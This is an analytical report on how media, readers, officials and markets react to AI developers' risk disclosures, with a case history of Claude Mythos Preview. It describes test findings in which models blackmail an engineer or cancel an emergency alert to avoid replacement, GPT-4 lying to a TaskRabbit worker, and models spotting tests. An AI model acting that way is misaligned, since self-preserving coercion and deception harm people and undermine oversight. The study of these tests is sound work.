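Nolan called 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gave a range of 65% to 96% for leading models. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek-R1's 79% was the lowest rate among the five models in the table, not among all 16.

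The 84% from May and the 96% at the top of VentureBeat's range come from different set-ups. The 84% was for a replacement with the same values, while VentureBeat's range was for models whose goals also conflicted with the company's. Readers who remembered the May figure but didn't know this might think that Claude Opus 4 had become more dangerous in a month.

The study's most extreme scenario let the models kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of them were willing to do so, at least when they faced both replacement and a conflict with the executive's plans. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the blackmail one. It also wrote that its experiments in general had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real uses would usually leave other options.

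Nolan quoted this limitation at length before giving any of the rates, and the summary above the article mentioned that the experiments left the models few options. This was better than most of the May coverage, but the headline still used the highest rate and left out the experimental setting. VentureBeat wrote that the models "didn't just malfunction when pushed into corners" but "deliberately chose harmful actions".

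The larger sample answered the objection that the May result might be peculiar to one company's model. Anthropic argued that the consistency across developers pointed to a more fundamental risk. But every model faced the same kind of forced choice, so the study added little evidence about how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, connected the study to the "media attention" that the original blackmail result had attracted. The coverage may have encouraged Anthropic to publish more detail, though the order of events does not prove it.

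### Criticism from the UK AI Security Institute

A month later, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). *Lessons from a Chimp* compares studies of AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The blackmail test is one of its examples.

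The ape research had looked like a success for years. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all of his own chimpanzee Nim's interactions with trainers and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only repeated a request for an orange. The less exciting explanation was that Nim signed more or less at random until he got what he wanted.

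Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, using vague theories, and attributing human mental states to models without good reason. They also note that the media have picked up this research, "often in lurid terms", and that it could significantly affect policy.

The blackmail test does better on some of these points than on others. It produced a rate over many runs rather than an anecdote. Anthropic also varied whether the replacement shared the model's values, which is a partial control. A fuller set of controls would include runs that remove the threat of replacement, delete the instruction about long-term goals, or add a third option, with the blackmail rate reported for each. Anthropic wrote that the model preferred ethical options when it had them, but gave no figure for this in the passage about blackmail.

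Another, less exciting explanation is that the model may simply be continuing a story. It has learned from a great deal of fiction, and the emails contain a threat and a secret that would embarrass a named person. Summerfield and colleagues observe that training data contain all sorts of human schemes, which models can probably copy. If the model is continuing a story, words like "self-preservation" are misleading, but the behaviour could still do harm. With access to a real mailbox, the model would send the engineer the same threat whether it "wanted" to survive or was playing a part.

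Besides its argument about consistency across developers, Anthropic had offered another defence before the criticism appeared. Jan Leike, who led its safety work, told Axios in May that behaviour of this kind justified thorough testing. The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible in principle, and say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

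The value of a contrived blackmail test depends on its purpose. If Anthropic wants to know whether blackmail is possible at all, one scenario is enough, and the result is a good reason to build safeguards. A regulator who wants to know how likely blackmail is in a bank's email system can learn almost nothing from the same result without controls and an estimate of how often such situations arise. Anthropic's caveats fit the first purpose, but a headline that a model "will likely blackmail you" makes a claim about likelihood.

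The same uncertainty would apply to a reassuring result. If a later model never attempts blackmail in this scenario, it may have become safer, or it may have detected a well-known test, since models can often distinguish tests from real use.

### GPT-2 and the CAPTCHA story

News coverage also dropped the qualifications from two earlier OpenAI warnings. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version of it. OpenAI said it was worried about malicious uses, such as the mass production of fake news, and described the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. It had published samples of the model's writing but had no evidence that anyone had used the model to cause harm. Many headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had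 seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The other case comes from the GPT-4 system card of March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, was testing whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

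Researchers had set up the exercise and helped the model with the web steps it could not do itself, but people often retold it as the story of an AI that hired a human and tricked him on its own initiative. The card also reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at the larger task of replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The lie was real and fairly illustrates what the model could write. The retelling mainly exaggerated how independently the model had acted.

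### What news about AI risk usually covers

Despite these cases, two large studies of AI coverage suggest that the news was not full of stories about rogue machines, at least up to October 2024, when the studies' samples end.

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles published from January 2022 onwards by outlets in six countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to pick out the articles that reported negative effects of AI and summarise each effect. This produced 36,793 effects from 12,385 articles, which GPT-4o then sorted into seven categories. On a sample of 300 effects that people had also sorted, it scored 0.90 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

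The table gives the share of articles in each country that mentioned three of the categories. An article could count towards more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
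| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to the blackmail test, appeared in 20.0% of American articles. But this category also covers ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily.

Coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning. Among American outlets, malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from the right and 36.2% from the left, both higher than the shares for outlets nearer the centre. The two sides often meant different things by malicious use. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets worried about governments using AI to push a leftist agenda, while left-leaning ones worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. In coverage of system failures, outlets on the right wrote more about extinction and loss of control, and those on the left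 wrote more about weak guardrails.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, covers a broader sample of 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Risks to society, mostly economic disruption and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and bias appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks, which here include loss of control and AI that works against human interests, appeared in only 7.24%. The figure was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones.

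These percentages are less reliable than those from the six countries. GPT-4o's F1 score was only 0.60 on this harder set of categories, and the researchers judged that it had put 14.6% of the effects in a checked sample into an irrelevant category. They therefore reported only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the true cases. Such errors are probably too small to explain the gap between 50.6% and 7.24%, but they may explain the gap between left and right.

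Both studies used the same database and left out most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls. The six-country study retrieved the text of only 17.5%. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the subscription newspapers that many investors read. Both studies also counted every article equally, whether it was a front-page story or a short item on an inside page.

Even so, the results suggest that the press doesn't simply cover whatever is most alarming. Up to late 2024, reporters wrote far more about jobs, elections and privacy than about the catastrophic risks that most of the developers' thresholds address. People who followed AI in the news would have read about the developers' main concerns fairly rarely, which may have made a story like the blackmail test stand out more. Neither study compared articles with the documents behind them, so neither can show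 how accurately reporters described a given finding.

### Whether the exaggeration starts with the company

Research on health news has made that comparison, and it attributes much of the exaggeration to press offices. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) examined 462 press releases from 20 British universities, the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. It looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went beyond the paper's, claims of cause and effect where the paper had found only a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals.

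| Exaggeration | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to humans | 86% | 10% |

The study was observational, so it does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Still, the differences are large, and reporters who work quickly from a press release will tend to repeat its mistakes. Universities that exaggerated did not clearly get more coverage.

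A launch post is the closest thing an AI developer has to such a press release, but the post for Claude Opus 4 does not seem to have been the source of the alarming coverage. The BBC quoted its claim about "new standards for coding, advanced reasoning, and AI agents", but the blackmail finding came from the system card. The phrase "extremely harmful actions" in the BBC's first sentence also came from the card, where Anthropic had used it to summarize the findings. Reporters copied the company's dramatic words accurately, but some left out the conditions that the company had attached to them.

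Anthropic's staff and its later research sometimes used stronger language than the card. The BBC quoted an X post in which Aengus Lynch, who describes himself as a safety researcher at Anthropic, claimed that blackmail occurs in all leading models "regardless of what goals they're given". In the June study, Anthropic wrote that the models "calculated" harmful behaviour "as the optimal path", and Nolan quoted the sentence near the end of her article. VentureBeat's "deliberately chose" is hardly stronger. Some of the language from June that Summerfield and colleagues object to therefore came from the developer.

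A study modeled on Sumner's could test this across many system cards. Researchers would list the conditions attached to each alarming finding, such as the two-option limit, and check whether they appear in the card's summary, the launch post, public statements by staff and the news stories. If reporters usually keep conditions that are in the summary but omit those that come five pages later, developers could prevent much of the problem by moving the conditions into the summary. If reporters omit them in both cases, the cause is in how newsrooms handle the findings.

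## Experiments and surveys on how readers take AI warnings

Researchers mostly study what readers conclude from AI warnings by running experiments on members of the public, who answer questions minutes after reading. Surveys of officials and investors reach decision-makers, but they cannot show what changed anyone's mind because researchers don't control what the respondents have read.

### Verbs that make a model sound human

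Verbs such as "blackmailed" and "schemed" describe a model as if it were a person with intentions. Critics argue that such anthropomorphic language leads people to overestimate AI systems. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it changes readers' opinions.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and then answered more questions. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

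Of these, 718 read about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, like the one that suggests films on Netflix. About half read a version that described the AI in human-like terms, and the rest read the same content in neutral wording. To make the neutral version, the researchers replaced verbs associated with people and reworded sentences that presented the AI as the one acting. For example, where the human-like version of one article said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", the neutral version said "the mechanisms behind them".

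The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works. Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, whether AI will match human teachers.

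The results are less clear for language models alone, the systems described in stories about blackmail. Seven outcomes favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and the question about teachers gave weak evidence of an effect. One weak positive among 13 outcomes could easily be chance. But the inconclusive outcomes include loss of human control and the responsibility of the AI itself, the two outcomes that a verb like "schemed" seems most likely to influence. The combined result on loss of control therefore depends heavily on recommendation systems, which few people expect to escape human control.

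The experiment could also have missed small effects. With 175 and 162 readers in the two language-model groups, a conventional significance test has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but would usually miss a difference half that size. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could matter across a large population or build up over years of reading. Still, two earlier studies they cite also found no overall effect of anthropomorphic or trust-related wording on how people judge AI products.

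The result is harder to apply to a headline about blackmail. The edited articles were neutral explanations of how a technology works, so the researchers could change the verbs without changing the facts. In "AI system resorts to blackmail", the verb phrase describes the event being reported. Under the same editing rules, the headline might become "Blackmail threats appear in AI system's output", which is still alarming.

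If content matters more than style, as Hou and colleagues suggest, the conditions that reporters left out of the blackmail story probably misled readers more than the verbs did. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers four versions of the story, with human-like or neutral verbs and with or without the fact that the model had only two options. They would then ask how often readers expect an office assistant to behave this way.

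### What a packet of warnings changed

The other 97 participants read three texts about severe dangers: a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google; and Anthropic's article on agentic misalignment, which describes the blackmail test. Hou and colleagues wanted to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all.

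Participants rated AI's effect on society less favourably afterwards, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. These figures measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change, so a modest shift shared by most participants can produce a very large Bayes factor.

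The result on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society both times. The researchers first asked how well safety testing can eliminate flaws, keep hackers out and protect people from harm, but afterwards asked how well it can prevent misuse, false statements and unexpected outcomes. Participants may simply have thought that testing is less effective at the second set of tasks. This does not affect the comparison between human-like and neutral wording, since both groups answered the same questions. But it could affect the result for the 97 readers of the warnings, because the researchers compared them only with their own earlier answers.

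The same problem affects the results on loss of control, which were inconclusive even though the packet discussed AI systems that seek power. Participants rated mild statements before reading, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and much stronger ones afterwards, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. People's reluctance to agree with stronger claims could have hidden a real increase in worry.

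Participants also described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the warnings. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is lower than one they call weak in the paper's next paragraph. The descriptions before and after the warnings were also of different conversations.

This part of the study comes close to measuring how the public reacts to a developer's risk report. One comprehension question asked what kind of experiments Anthropic had used, and the right answer was artificial simulations. Most participants therefore probably knew that the blackmail was staged, unlike someone who had only seen a headline, but their opinion of AI still got worse. The effect of Anthropic's article can't be separated from that of the other two texts, because everyone in the group read all three.

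### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

Some critics of catastrophic warnings worry more about distraction than exaggeration. They fear that people thinking about extinction may stop caring about biased software or false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025).

In three online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, drew attention to its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis later. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential ones.

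This is better evidence about news coverage than results from a seven-page reading packet, because many people see only the headline. The sample was also more than ten times as large as Hou and colleagues'. The result is strong evidence against the claim that catastrophic headlines immediately make the public indifferent to other harms.

Experiments and surveys of readers are weaker evidence about what governments do than about what readers think. Legislative committees can hold only so many hearings, so warnings about catastrophe could push discrimination by AI off the agenda even if voters remain just as worried about it. To test that, researchers would have to track hearings and bills as well as opinions.

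### Who gives the warning

Neither experiment varied who gave the warning, although in theory a developer's commercial interests should affect how far readers believe it.

Doctors face a similar problem when they read drug trials funded by manufacturers. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American physicians summaries of invented trials, varying each trial's quality and stated funder. The odds that a physician would prescribe the drug were about half as high for company-funded trials as for trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. The physicians discounted rigorous company trials as well as poor ones. Expert readers may therefore also discount good evidence because of its source.

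A developer's safety claim resembles a favourable drug trial because both help a company sell its product. A capability warning at least appears to go against the developer's interest, which may make it more credible. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal persuaded few readers when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. By analogy, readers should believe a developer's warnings more readily than its reassurances, unless they regard the warnings as advertising.

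Journalists could tell readers that the developer profits from the model, but readers may still not discount its claims enough. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A developer might not exaggerate more if a journalist disclosed its interest, since it would not be making the disclosure itself.

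The evidence on AI companies comes from a survey rather than an experiment. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used nationally representative American data from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted the government more were more likely to support these measures. People who perceived greater risk were also more supportive of restrictions.

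These are correlations, and a liking for AI may explain both trust in the companies and opposition to restrictions. But if the pattern also holds for people reading a warning, the readers most willing to believe a developer are the least likely to want the rules its warning might justify. Readers who distrust the developer already favour restrictions, and may take its warning as an admission of guilt.

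### Officials and investors as readers

Unlike Prolific participants, ministers and fund managers have staff who can read the system card, may get private briefings, and can lose a lot by being wrong. Some of these differences should make them less sensitive to a headline.

An official who doesn't believe a warning may still act on it because voters believe it. Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* that public concern about AI was a central issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. An investor who considers a warning absurd may likewise sell shares in a software company because she expects others to panic. An experiment that measures only belief would miss both reactions.

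*Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers conducted in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which suggests that they would rely on someone else's summary of a risk report. Most supported government oversight. Republicans were less supportive at first, but a majority of them favoured regulation by the second survey.

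The change may have come from news coverage, use of ChatGPT or the positions of national politicians, and the survey cannot separate these causes. Local officials also have little power over the companies that build the largest models, so their answers are a doubtful guide to how a national security adviser or a bank supervisor would respond.

### The Federal Reserve's survey of market contacts

In a survey for the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 Financial Stability Report, 87% of market professionals named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the previous survey, making it the most frequently cited risk.

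Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey about 20 people at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms twice a year. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* covers the spring survey. WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025) and Infobae's *Casi nueve de cada diez consultados por la Reserva Federal* (2026) report the share of respondents who named AI in the autumn surveys, and their reasons. The numbers of people in brackets are inferred from the percentages in the table.

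| Survey | Contacts | Named AI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 23 | 30% (7) | Share prices that depend on enthusiasm for AI |
| March–April 2026 | 20 | 50% (10) | Share valuations, spending funded by debt, job losses |
| September–October 2026 | 23 | 87% (20) | Share valuations and weak earnings, cybersecurity, complex financing |

In the spring, staff asked which shocks over the next 12 to 18 months would, "if realized", do the most damage to the functioning of the financial system. A respondent could therefore name AI while thinking such a shock was unlikely or believing the models themselves were safe.

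In the spring, the contacts gave only economic reasons for naming AI, though the Federal Reserve mentioned elsewhere in the same report that AI systems had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws. By autumn, the contacts were raising security too. According to Infobae, they feared attacks by sophisticated state groups and damage caused by advanced models themselves.

The market professionals' other two reasons for seeing AI as a risk were also financial, and well grounded. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing infrastructure by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. A headline that 87% of market professionals see AI as a risk could easily lead readers to think they all fear dangerous models.

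The contacts could also name cyberattacks as a separate risk. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the share who did rose from 20% to 43%. That is a rise from four people to ten, and some of them may have been thinking of ordinary hackers. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) reports that the contacts named AI most often but considered cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt potentially the most severe risks.

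With so few people, chance can produce large swings. If both groups in 2026 were random draws from the same population, a difference as large as the one for AI would occur about 2% of the time, and one as large as the one for cyberattacks about 12% of the time. The rise in concern about AI is therefore probably real among the kind of people the bank consults, but the rise for cyberattacks could be due to chance. The bank chooses its contacts, so the results may not hold for investors in general. Schroeder's article gave the percentages without mentioning that they came from 23 people.

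Even if the increase is real, news coverage may not have caused it. Between the two surveys of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and companies borrowed heavily to build data centres. AI shares also fell in September, while the staff were conducting the autumn survey. The contacts could have learned of these events from the news, their own security teams or market prices. The survey dates rule out only later events, such as the midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in November.

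## Case history: governments and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within eight weeks, the US Treasury had summoned bank chiefs over it, central banks in Britain and Canada had raised concerns, and President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. Reporters and officials have disclosed enough dates to test how much news coverage contributed to these reactions, which a survey of market contacts cannot do.

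### What Anthropic announced

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch post, described a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The post gave three examples, all since repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg had gone undetected even though automated tests had hit the faulty line five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

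Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers built similar models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic gave up general sales for the time being but expected at least some of these organisations to become paying customers.

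In the system card, Anthropic explained that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. It concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low", a claim that covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misalignment, and the automation of research. Anthropic discussed cyberattacks in a separate chapter, and in the launch post it warned that the consequences could be severe if the ability to carry them out spread. The warning does not contradict the low-risk conclusion because they are about different dangers.

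### Three possible causes

Officials may have acted because they saw alarming headlines or because Anthropic briefed them privately. Or the policies may already have been under way, and officials would have done much the same without Mythos. These causes can also combine, as when an official reads about a leak and asks the company for a briefing.

Process tracing is a method for testing explanations like these. A researcher lists the steps that a causal account of one case requires, then checks whether each step happened, and in the right order. For example, a headline can only have caused a meeting if it came first. Political scientists call this a hoop test. Failing it rules out the account, but passing it doesn't confirm the account. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain unless the account were true, such as an email in which a minister forwards an article and tells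 her staff to call the banks. The lack of a smoking gun does little to weaken an account, because such emails rarely become public.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Fortune reports on Mythos, using a draft post that Anthropic had exposed by mistake |
| 29 March | Axios reports that Anthropic is privately warning top officials |
| About 31 March | Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent question technology chiefs about AI security |
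| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell meet bank chiefs |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets major banks |
| 14 April | The governor of the Bank of England warns of major cyber risks |
| 4 May | *The New York Times* reports that the White House is considering safety tests for new models |
| 21 May | Trump abandons the signing of an executive order |
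| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order |
| 3 June | Senator Elizabeth Warren writes to Bessent |
| 1 July | The European Commission confirms that an offer of access has not yet produced any |

The press reported on Mythos before its launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, writes that Anthropic's leaked draft described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Shares in security companies fell after Fortune's report. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) then reported that Anthropic was telling officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios did not say when these warnings began, so they may have started before the leak or because of it.

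The call with technology chiefs took place a week before the launch, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on the call. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a similar call in April and reports that Vance had grown more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, but gives no source for the briefing. The call followed the leak on either date, so both the coverage account and the briefing account pass the hoop test here.

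### The bank meeting

On launch day, Bessent and Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The article, dated 10 April, called the meeting previously unreported. The law firm memo *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026) cites CNBC and NBC reports dated 8 April, which is also after the meeting.

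Coverage of the launch is very unlikely to have caused a meeting on the same day. Fortune's launch story, for example, appeared at 2 pm Washington time. Bessent would have had to see the news, enlist Powell and gather five bank chiefs in the rest of the day. He might just have managed it, because many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting and the invitations went out at short notice. But if CNBC's report is right, Bessent had questioned Amodei about AI security a week earlier and did not need a launch story to alert him.

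Coverage of the March leak could still have contributed, but an official alarmed by the leak had no obvious reason to wait until 7 April, while one who knew the launch date did. The timing is only moderate evidence of private briefings, because the bankers' presence in Washington that week also explains it.

The evidence of briefings is more direct. Anthropic's launch post mentioned ongoing discussions with US officials. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quoted a company official who said Anthropic was briefing bodies including the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* cited a source close to the matter who said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the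 release. The first two statements come from Anthropic and the third may too, and the company benefits from looking responsible. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers wrote that the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected Anthropic's discussions with officials, but that was their inference.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, came closest to an official explanation. Asked on Fox News about the meeting, he said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out", which suggests that the company and the government had been in contact. But Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Hassett may have been taking some credit for a decision Anthropic had already made.

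Overall, private briefings are the most likely main cause of the bank meeting. The leak may have made officials more receptive to them.

### Central banks outside the United States

The best evidence that news coverage moved an official is a remark by Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. On 14 April he said that central banks had to understand the new model quickly. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes him as saying that he woke up to the news about Anthropic on what he thought was "last Friday". That Friday was 10 April, three days after the launch, when the American bank meeting was in the news.

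If Bailey remembered the day correctly, reports of other officials' alarm affected him more than the launch did. An availability cascade begins this way, when people treat one another's concern as evidence. But he may have misremembered the day, or heard from a colleague in Washington.

The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with Canada's major banks on the same Friday. The discussion probably took more than a few hours to arrange, so the launch itself or contact with American officials is a more likely cause than that morning's articles.

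The Bank of England also planned tests of AI that month, but they would focus on a different risk, "herding", in which many AI systems make the same trades at once and deepen a market fall. Insurance Journal (2026) mentioned Mythos immediately after describing the tests, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the tests for a response to it.

Other supervisors sounded calmer. A European Banking Authority official said in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) that the authority had been hiring cybersecurity specialists and was "not starting from scratch". Eight days after Bailey's warning, a group convened by the Bank of England called the financial sector "prepared" for frontier AI, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

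Retail Banker International reported that Sam Woods, who runs the Bank of England's supervisory arm, expected AI tools to force banks to repair flaws faster, and that such repairs were already the main cause of outages in the financial system. Banks could therefore face disruption even if no attacker used Mythos against them.

### Officials who wanted access

Anthropic restricted the model's release, which made the company's warning harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, but most bank supervisors and banks had not. One senior banker told the Financial Times that the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know whether they were.

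Much of the official activity that followed was therefore about getting access to the model. CISA still had no access two weeks after the launch, although other US agencies were using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). British banks still had no access on 29 May. According to Reuters, Bailey told Bloomberg TV that Anthropic was willing to share the model but that the matter seemed to be caught up in a process with the US administration. TheWrap had earlier cited a report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause expanding access. On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations.

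The European Commission had even more trouble getting access. Anthropic was in talks with it by mid-April, but in May The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that "four or five meetings" had not led to access. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the Commission its own new model, which increased the pressure on Anthropic. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for the model.

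Four days later *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that this was only an offer and that the two sides still had to settle the terms of secure access. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access following a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). For at least a month, then, it would have been wrong to count the June headline as a policy outcome.

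### Whether the American order was already under way

The Trump administration had reasons to dismiss Anthropic's warning. It was in a legal dispute with the company over military uses of its models, and Trump had written in February that the government would not do business with it again. Yet *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that by 17 April Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was preparing to meet Amodei about Mythos.

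David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of Anthropic, also took the warning seriously. He said people should always ask whether the company was using fear as a tactic, but that this time the danger looked more real. He reasoned that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding and exploiting its flaws. He therefore judged the claim partly against what he already knew about the technology, so neither headlines nor briefings fully explain his reaction.

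On 4 May, *The New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an order that would let several agencies test new models for safety. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* added that officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead testing of models used by federal, state and local governments. Two sources said the plan was fairly far along, and one said work on it had begun before the release of Mythos.

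This is the most specific evidence that the policy was already under way, but it comes from one anonymous person and concerns only models that governments use. The order of 2 June has no such requirement and deals with access to powerful models before their release, whether or not a government intends to use them. Even if the source is right about the Pentagon plan, that would not show that the June order was already in preparation.

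Existing arrangements with developers are better evidence of continuity. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had spent years testing models with AI companies, and announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 6 May, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The June order extended this kind of testing to security agencies and the Treasury, and added a scheme for coordinating software repairs.

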